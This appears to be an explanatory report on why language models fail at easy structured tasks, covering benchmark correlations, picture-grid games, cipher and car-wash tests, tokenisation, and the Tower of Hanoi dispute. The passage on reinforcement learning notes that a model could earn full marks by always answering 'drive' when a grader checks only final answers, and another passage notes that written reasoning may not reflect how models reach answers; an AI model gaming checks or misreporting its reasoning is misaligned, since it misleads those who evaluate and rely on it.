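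When models score near the maximum on a test, test makers write harder ones, so the collections that researchers analyse consist mostly of hard tests. The ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis include graduate-level science, contest mathematics and scientific programming, but none tests elementary counting or copying. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from his main analysis because too few models had scores on it.

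The test closest to a simple structured task in both studies is IFBench, which checks whether a model follows exact, verifiable instructions. It had a loading of 0.86 in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, so models that are better at hard science also tend to be better at following explicit instructions. This is evidence against treating performance on easy tasks as unrelated to performance on hard ones.

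A general factor summarises only the tests used to calculate it. Scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest may correlate because both require knowledge and long chains of reasoning. Counting mugs in a photograph also requires reading the picture accurately, which neither of them tests. Nobody can know how strongly scores on such a task correlate with the factor until several models have tried it.

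Even among Kearns's 19 text tasks, the correlations vary a great deal. Two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93. Sports Understanding, which asks whether a statement about sport is plausible, and Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, correlated at 0.11. (Both offer only two answers, so a weak model gets about half right by guessing, and luck blurs the comparison.)

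### The NeuroCognition tests

Haznitrama and colleagues built the NeuroCognition benchmark to measure some of the basic abilities that standard benchmarks leave out. It adapts three tests that psychologists use on people, and they gave it to ten models, most released in 2025.

One of the tests, spatial working memory, fits the definition of a simple structured task well. The easy version has eight boxes, one of which hides a token. The player opens one box at a time. Once found, the token moves to a box that has not yet held it, and the game ends when every box has held it or after 64 guesses. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for pointless moves such as reopening a box the player already knows to be empty. The models could see the full history of their moves, so they didn't have to remember anything.

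Each model played a text version with numbered boxes and a version that showed only a picture of a grid. The scores are averages over three runs. The last row gives the average score of 11 people who could also see the history.

| Player | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.04 |
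| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GLM 4.6V | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM 4.5V | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Six of the ten models fell from perfect or nearly perfect scores to almost zero when the same game was shown as a picture. Some of this drop has little to do with spatial reasoning. In the picture version, the player had to name a box by column and row, counting from zero, and Grok 4.1 Fast named a box that didn't exist in 51 of its 64 guesses. GLM 4.6V almost never gave an answer the program could read. But people did almost perfectly with the same coordinates, and a company that needed the task done couldn't use either model's output. Newer models may do much better, as Gemini 3 Pro already did.

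Another of the tests, Raven's matrices, asks the player to work out the rule behind a three-by-three grid of patterns and pick the missing piece. It isn't a simple structured task, because its rules are not explicit, but the results are just as uneven. On the picture version, people average 81%, the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, got 49%, and GPT-5 got 28%. Guessing would give 12.5%. On a version made of letters and symbols, nine people averaged 43% and GPT-5 got 54%. The models did best relative to people on the remaining test, sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

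The models' average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. So the standard benchmarks ranked the ten models in roughly the same order as NeuroCognition did overall, even though most of the models failed completely at the easy picture game. For the picture version of Raven's matrices, the correlation with the standard benchmarks was only 0.09. With only ten models, both correlations are imprecise, and the true value of the second could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

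Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for models and for people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worst on roughly the same versions as people. For the other eight models, the agreement was close to zero or negative. Where it was negative, the models tended to do relatively better on the versions that people found harder.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on this kind of mismatch. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation:

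z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations better than the average person. To stop one extreme result from dominating, they cut off any value beyond a limit, for example 3 or −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the resulting values over all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ ((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) ÷ N ]

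One example uses two models and two tests. The first test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 15 questions. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid.

| Model | Test | Model's score | Human average | Human standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 13.20 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
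| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grid puzzles | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8 points | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 14.25 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Grid puzzles | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, so J is 1.50 and 0.91 respectively. The newer model did better on both tests, but it gained more on the grid puzzles, where its predecessor had scored below the human average, so its profile is smoother.

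Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks can't show whether models in general are becoming less jagged. The result depends heavily on which tasks are included. If a third task were added on which Gemini 3 Pro did so badly that its z was −3, its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19, even though the model hadn't changed. The human averages also come from different groups, since the mathematics figure is for experts.

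A low index doesn't mean a model is good either, because a model equally far below people at everything would score 0, which counts as perfectly smooth.

The cut-off is a particular problem for simple structured tasks, because people's scores on them hardly differ. If people average 99% on a task with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that gets 96% has a z of −3. A model that gets 40% has a z of −59, which the cut-off also turns into −3. The index treats the two models as equally bad, but a company might be able to use the first one if somebody checked its work.

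## How training produces errors on easy cases

People call a task easy when it takes few steps and little knowledge. Language models learn from examples, so they do best on inputs that resemble many of those examples. Some cases that look trivial to people rarely appear in training, and models can fail on them while doing well on tasks people find much harder.

### The 15-puzzle experiment

Bhatia's small model, trained only on sliding-tile puzzles, is useful for studying how training produces errors on easy cases because he knew exactly what was in its training data. In the 15-puzzle, fifteen numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four grid with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order.

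Bhatia generated a million random boards and had an ordinary program solve each one. He wrote each solution as a line of tokens, sixteen for the starting board and then one for each tile moved. The model learned to predict the next token in these lines.

He then tested the model on 3,000 random boards that weren't in its training data. On 2,996 of them, it played the same moves as the teaching program would have. It solved two more by a different route and failed on two. Memorised answers can't account for this, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion possible boards and the model was trained on roughly one in ten million of them.

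Bhatia gave the model a sliding-tile puzzle that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and failed. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them.

Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Most need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer. A million random boards would probably include none that easy, so the model had probably never started from one.

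Yet every one of those million solutions passes through a board that is one move from the end. In training, such positions came up only as the result of a long series of moves, never written out as a starting board. A model may therefore use a skill reliably in the middle of a long task but fail when the task requires only that skill.

### How far the analogy goes

Large general models should be less fragile than Bhatia's. They learn from much of the web, where easy sums are probably more common than hard ones. They also go through further training after learning to predict text, and many can write intermediate steps or run code, which Bhatia's model could not do.

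His model's weakness would also be simple to fix. Random sampling would take about three billion boards to produce a thousand that can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but a programmer could make such boards directly by starting from the solved board and sliding a few tiles. Doing this for a general model is much harder because nobody has a list of the easy cases missing from its training.

General models have also failed at sliding puzzles, probably because they lacked practice. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes such failures in models from early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.5. It expresses certainty that the models would succeed if they trained on these puzzles, and concern that all their other training didn't carry over. Bhatia's experiment supports the claim about practice, since a tiny model with the right practice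 became almost perfect on ordinary boards. His model had no other training, so the experiment can't test whether such training carries over.

The experiment shows that a model can be nearly perfect on typical cases and still always fail on easier ones. It doesn't show how often this happens in large models, or on which tasks.

### Common answers and rare answers

Next-word prediction also makes a model more accurate on some answers than on others, even for the same kind of question. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system built to predict internet text should do better when the task, the input or the correct answer is common in such text. This should hold even when a fixed rule determines the answer and how common it is has no bearing on whether it is correct.

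They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, many of them simple and structured. In a shift cipher, for example, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the reader shifts the letters back. GPT-4's accuracy varied as they had predicted:

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely one |
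| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is an unlikely one |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual version of the game | 23% for a rare version |

GPT-4's wrong answers could be quite fluent. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." from a cipher with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

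A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model weighs two possible words as follows:

odds of writing the right word = how strongly the input favours it × how common it is compared with the wrong word

If the coded text favours the right word by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times more common in that position, the odds are 20 × 1/100, or 1 to 5, and the model will usually write the wrong word. If the right word is instead 100 times more common, the odds in its favour are 2,000 to 1. How common a word is can change a language model's answer because the model is often uncertain what the input says, whereas a program that decodes the cipher exactly is certain of each letter.

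In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured the second part of that product separately. They gave small Gemma and Llama models strings of random letters and asked which of 26 shifts had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence about the shift, so an unbiased solver would give each one a probability of about 4%. All three models gave some shifts clearly higher probabilities than others, and those shifts differed from model to model.

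Reasoning before answering reduces the problem. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. o1 did far better than its predecessors on rare versions of tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

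McCoy and colleagues suspected that some tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, but its accuracy was 99.9% and 100% respectively, so accuracy alone would not show the extra work. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because a reasoning model also produces its intermediate text by prediction, and that running code for such steps might avoid it.

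Two later studies fit the same pattern. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's decoding accuracy declined from the first character to the third unless the message was in English words and the shift was 3, as in the classic Caesar cipher. This suggests that it had partly memorised the familiar version. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate written instructions for a task. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet.

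None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well decode any shift cipher correctly. The effect has shrunk a lot since GPT-4, so GPT-4's figures are out of date, but the direction of the effect is still useful for choosing test cases. If a model copies part numbers, the riskiest ones are probably those that differ by one digit from a much more common number.

### Familiar cues and unstated requirements

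In February 2026, a question much like the repair-shop one from Sri Lanka spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive?

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) made each model choose whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive, the correct answer. When he asked every model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Perplexity's model Sonar chose to drive on the single try, giving the reason that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same argument in the next ten runs but concluded each time that the person should walk.

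Wunderlich also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said to drive. That beats 46 of the 53 models, but it is low for a question whose answer seems obvious. The question is partly a trick for people too, especially when they answer quickly.

The usual explanation is that models have learned to associate short distances with walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven models whose parameters are public, which let them read the exact probability of each answer. They calculated a score:

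s = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive s means that the model prefers walking. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for two trips, one to a car wash and one to a coffee shop. Whether to walk or drive to the coffee shop depends on the distance, but the sensible answer for the car wash is always to drive. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its curve of s against distance would be flat for the car wash.

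No model's curve was flat. In all seven, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee (the correlations were 0.80 to 0.97). It was just lower by a roughly constant amount:

s for the car wash ≈ s for coffee − a constant

Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car therefore acted as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving because its preference for walking was weak, even for getting coffee 10 metres away.

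Li and colleagues also changed the wording and found that contradicting the distance affected the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as contradicting the goal. With neutral replacement words, the ratio was only 1.2 to 19, so they put little weight on its exact size.

GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer shows why it isn't enough to ask trick questions and count the right answers, since a model that always recommends driving would get full marks. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions. In one version a hidden requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it, such as changing a couch to a lamp. They tested ten models, four of which appear here with the people who checked the scenarios:

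| | Met the requirement when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. (The figures for people are slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most of these people agreed.) The models still had the most trouble noticing the car wash type of requirement, that something has to be at the destination. They met it 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds. On average, models said to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to get new tyres put on a car.

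Better prompts may not solve this. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), a prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation and the task before answering raised its accuracy on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. Giving it details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy to only 30%. But Jo tested only a question to which driving is the right answer, so the first prompt may have made the model more likely to recommend driving in general.

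Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on four other models, using both versions of each scenario. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably made the model better at telling the two versions apart, and the improvement was small. Stating the requirement explicitly helped the models that tended to miss it, and is the more dependable fix when the user knows the requirement in advance.

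Models usually have the knowledge they fail to use. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, but included numbers that made them look like calculation problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but did the task anyway in 44% of cases. When asked only about the underlying fact, models could often supply it, so an exam question on that fact would often miss the weakness. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had failed, so ordinary requests should cause far fewer failures.

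Misleading cues can also cause errors on simple structured tasks, even though these tasks state everything needed to solve them. Mitchell cites a study by Apple researchers in which models did much worse on arithmetic problems that included an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average.

### Skills that a program can check

Karpathy's more recent explanation of jaggedness concerns reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works only if the model can start again easily and the program can mark the result without a person's help.

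In a November 2025 post that MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy argued that models will improve fastest at tasks a program can verify, possibly surpassing top experts, and more slowly at tasks that depend on creativity or common sense. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes models' abilities as spiking near the areas where they can be trained on verifiable tasks.

This explains the broad pattern of the past two years well. Progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, where a program can run the code or check the proof. *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (The Decoder, April 2026) reports that Karpathy also attributed some of the apparent contradiction to people comparing different products. People who see silly mistakes are often using a free voice assistant, while those who see a model program successfully for an hour are paying for a company's best model.

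It is less obvious why the account should predict errors on simple structured tasks, since their answers are checkable by definition. Karpathy's list of fast-improving tasks includes anything that looks like a puzzle with a correct answer. Yet some runs failed when *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking and three other models on the 8-puzzle, a smaller version of Bhatia's puzzle, without letting them run code. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* uses the car wash question as an example from outside the verifiable areas, but a program could mark the answer by looking for one word.

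Checkability improves a model's performance on a task only if somebody has turned the task into training exercises. Developers have more reason to do this for programming, which customers pay for, than for counting mugs. Karpathy made a similar adjustment in a 2026 talk, adding the attention a skill gets in training as a second dimension of jaggedness, according to a summary by MarketNews. His revised account predicts errors better but is harder to use, because buyers can see whether a task is checkable but usually can't see which tasks a company's models were trained on.

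A model can have gaps even on a task it has practised. If one exercise in 100,000 is of a particular awkward kind, a model that fails every exercise of that kind loses only 0.001 percentage points from its average, so training has little effect on the weakness. Training can also reward a bad method if the marking program checks only the final answer. If the answer to every exercise about a car wash were "drive", a model could get full marks on them by always recommending driving.

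### Partly learned skills and the training mixture

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) used small networks and an invented game to test whether a model that can do a hard task must also have the simpler skills that the task depends on. In each round, four weights land in five slots. The total weight in slot 1 makes the round low, middle or high. A high round turns a hidden switch on, a low round turns it off, and a middle round leaves it alone. The switch determines how likely each kind of round is to come next, and the network has to predict those probabilities.

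To do this, the network needs the total in slot 1 but never the totals in the other four. After training, Tsiokos fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal values. The classifier recovered the total for slot 1 with 97% to 98% accuracy and the totals for the other slots with 5% to 10% accuracy. The addition is the same in every slot, but the network kept the result only where its training task required it.

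The network's predictions were almost perfect on average, but on sequences that Tsiokos built to test it, the worst were off by about 0.25, the whole difference between the switch being on and off. Mistakes about whether a round was low, middle or high were concentrated near the cutoffs. Giving a network the exact totals removed some of the failures but not all, so partial learning explains only part of the unevenness.

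Tsiokos does not settle whether large models behave the same way. If they do, a model could learn just enough about counting to solve its training problems and still miscount in situations those problems never include. This also fits Bhatia's model, which could recognise a finished puzzle after playing it through, but not when given the finished puzzle at the start.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, approaches the question through theory. He defines a ceiling on how reliable any model can be at a task:

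ceiling = information that the input gives about the answer ÷ total uncertainty about the answer

In simple structured tasks, such as arithmetic, the input fully determines the answer, so a model can in principle be perfectly reliable. Its maximum reliability is lower on a task like writing a poem, where the best answer depends on the reader's taste. Ambiguity therefore can't explain a model's errors on simple structured tasks.

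How close a model gets to the ceiling depends on training. In Majumdar's theory, the remaining error depends on whichever is scarcer, training data or model size, and the mix of tasks in the data determines how quickly more of either helps. Extra training on one task can also worsen performance on others, particularly dissimilar ones. These results rest on mathematical assumptions about the training mix, and they describe average error, so they don't show which easy inputs a model will get wrong. But they do give a reason to doubt that a larger model will automatically close a gap caused by missing data.

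### Mitchell's interpretation and the reply to it

Mitchell thinks these strange and inconsistent errors show that whatever internal picture of the world a language model has, it isn't like ours. People learn by acting on the world, with bodies and motives of their own, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text. She also worries about models being right for the wrong reasons. For example, a 2018 paper described a program that classified skin lesions very accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph.

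Like Martínez, she notes that human exams weren't designed for a model trained on much of the internet. In *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, she discusses McCoy and colleagues' work as one of her favourite recent papers, alongside tests that change a problem's surface details but not the reasoning it needs.

Reasoning models haven't changed her mind. She told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that writing intermediate text improves the models' results, but that the text need not reflect how they reached their answers. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning, and that the intermediate text helps them find a useful pattern.

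The best reply is that critics keep describing obsolete models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a well-known set of Apple results on reasoning failures came from a training quirk in older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also thinks it is more productive to ask what models can do than to argue about how they do it. A good deal of evidence supports him. The gap in performance between common and rare tasks shrank sharply with o1. Quanta also notes that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, which would be unlikely if the model worked only by loose recall.

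Newer models still make errors of this kind. GPT-5.5, the model Bubeck named, avoided only 45.5% of Wu and colleagues' traps, though they chose those traps to be hard. Bubeck is right that old failures are poor evidence about what new models can do. Models' scores on different tests also correlate more strongly than people's do, so Mitchell goes too far when she writes that, unlike in people, one skill in AI doesn't predict similar skills.

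Mitchell's worry matters less when someone checks the answers. If a proof checker examines every line, how the model found the proof matters little. A company that acts on unchecked answers needs the model's method to work on the next input too. GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended driving to the car wash, but 24% of the time in Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, it acted on a requirement that wasn't there.

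## How tokens, long procedures and images produce errors

A model can also fail at an easy task because of the form in which it receives the problem, or because the task has too many steps. Better training data helps less with these errors than with those caused by a lack of practice.

### Letters and tokens

One of Karpathy's examples from 2024 was that ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier". A person who reads the word sees seven letters, but a language model receives a number for each token. Suppose its vocabulary splits the word in two:

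| Letters | Token | Number the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, r | bar | 2308 |
| r, i, e, r | rier | 7149 |

(The split and the numbers are invented, and different families of models have different vocabularies.)

The model can't tell from the number 7149 that the token contains two r's. It can learn this from text that spells words out, but such text is rare for most tokens. To answer immediately, it has to recall the letters of both tokens and count the r's before it writes anything.

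Spelling the word out removes most of the difficulty. Once the model has written "b, a, r, r, i, e, r", each letter is usually a separate token, and the model can count the r's one by one. It can also run a line of code, "barrier".count("r"), which gives 3 because ordinary programs store words letter by letter. A model that reasons before answering should have little trouble with this question. Errors are more likely when a company's software makes a model reply immediately with only a number.

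### Why written steps matter

To produce each token, a language model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one before. Longer texts take more computation in total, but the number of layers stays the same however hard the question is.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone describes 500 swaps of two cups. A model with 100 layers that names the final cup immediately has only 100 steps, one per layer, to work through all the swaps. It could combine several swaps into one if training had taught it how, but theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for any number of swaps. If the model instead writes down the ball's position after each swap, that position becomes part of its input, and it only has to work out one swap at a time.

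*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theoretical limits of transformers, the design behind most language models. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Writing enough steps extends that range.

RELIC tests whether models can carry out long procedures. Each question gives the model a grammar, a list of rewriting rules, and a string of symbols, and asks whether the grammar can produce the string. With the rules S → A B, A → x and B → y, for example, S becomes A B and then "x y", so the grammar produces "x y" but not "y x". Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars, some with several hundred rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the eight models, at 70.4%, but all eight fell to around chance on the largest grammars.

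The standard method for this problem takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs eight times the work. The models' written reasoning instead peaked at about a tenth of the permitted length, then got shorter as the strings got longer. The three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible, shifted from derivations based on the rules to guesses based on things like the string's length. o3's reasoning was hidden, so Petty and colleagues could only infer from its declining length that o3 made the same shift.

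Accuracy dropped fastest at lengths of 5 to 15 symbols, where a patient person with a small grammar could still do the task. Even when a model is allowed to write more steps, it evidently may not write enough of them. These models date from spring 2025, and few people could handle a grammar of 500 rules by hand either.

### How small errors add up

More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and in general:

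chance that all n steps are right = pⁿ

The Tower of Hanoi is the usual example. Disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others must move to the spare peg, and then they must all move again to go on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, giving 1 move for one disk, 3 for two, 7 for three and 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks.

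Ten disks need 1,023 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

The formula also gives the number of steps a model can manage with a chosen chance of success s:

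n = log s ÷ log p

A model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that a gain in accuracy too small to matter on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also notes that real models depart from this relationship because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

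The same arithmetic applies to an office task such as copying 200 rows into a form. If a model copies each row correctly 99.9% of the time, the whole form will be perfect about 82% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on whether one wrong row spoils the form. In the Tower of Hanoi, one illegal move makes the whole solution fail.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, started a long argument about such puzzles. The researchers, all at Apple, gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three others:

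- In checker jumping, two rows of checkers have to swap places by sliding and jumping.
- In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Each puzzle can be made larger without changing its rules. A program checked every move. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could not run code.

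All the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The reply makes three main points:

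- Long solutions come up against the limit on a model's output. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- River crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the original paper counted these cases as failures.
- Several models did very well with 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves. He ran only a few trials.

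Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and point out that the models already struggled with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

The output limit is a weaker explanation. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full list of moves for at least 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal move usually came at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. A model that had stopped to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list.

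Simple accumulation of errors doesn't fully explain the results either, but it explains more than the word "collapse" suggests. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per move, its success rate would fall from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. On a graph, this would look like a sudden breakdown even though accuracy per move hadn't changed.

But a first error at around move 40 implies an accuracy of roughly 97.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its accuracy per move must therefore have been lower on the larger puzzles, even though the rules and the method are the same.

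### What later models did on the same puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or finishing. The model did much better on river crossing when the puzzles were limited to ones that have a solution, and it reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. Its worst results were for four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

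*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also casts doubt on the output explanation. In its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models had to write out whole Tower of Hanoi solutions, and no answer was cut short.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found abrupt declines, often of more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They interpret abrupt declines as evidence that models rely on brittle shortcuts, but a constant error rate can also produce them. Their checking program also rejected any answer with a formatting mistake, which becomes more likely as answers get longer.

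These results may already be out of date. Sébastien Bubeck has said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem Apple reported. If he meant these puzzles, his remark would apply to every leading model of late 2026.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, much weaker model that doesn't reason before answering, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the model made all of them correctly.

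Each request covered a single move. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, and it kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability:

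pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in a million steps is about 0.1%. Without voting, a perfect run would be practically impossible.

This works only if the mistakes are largely independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, but one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. The task must also divide into small steps, each passing a clear position to the next, and somebody has to supply the strategy.

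Starting afresh at each step probably also helped. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, unlike in Apple's experiments, where the model's earlier moves stayed in its input. *LEAD* (2026), which used the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, also describes discarding the earlier history as a way to keep past errors from causing new ones.

Both sides of the Apple dispute were therefore partly right. The models made real mistakes long before they ran out of space, but a model can make such mistakes even if it has learned the method and carries out almost any single step correctly. For someone who needs a long procedure done in one go, the mistakes matter more than why they happen.

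### Many rules at once

A task can also be long because it has many rules. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured this with an exercise that closely fits the definition of a simple structured task. The model gets a text of random words and a list of rules for replacing one word with another, and it has to copy the text with the replacements made.

Most of the seven models were small and cheap, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models' chance of making a correct replacement fell to 50% at between 10 rules (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and 36 rules (GPT-4o mini). Models that handled many rules didn't always handle long texts. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni reached the 50% level at 34 rules but after only 842 words of its answer, whereas Nemotron 3 Ultra reached it at 17 rules but after more than 39,000 words.

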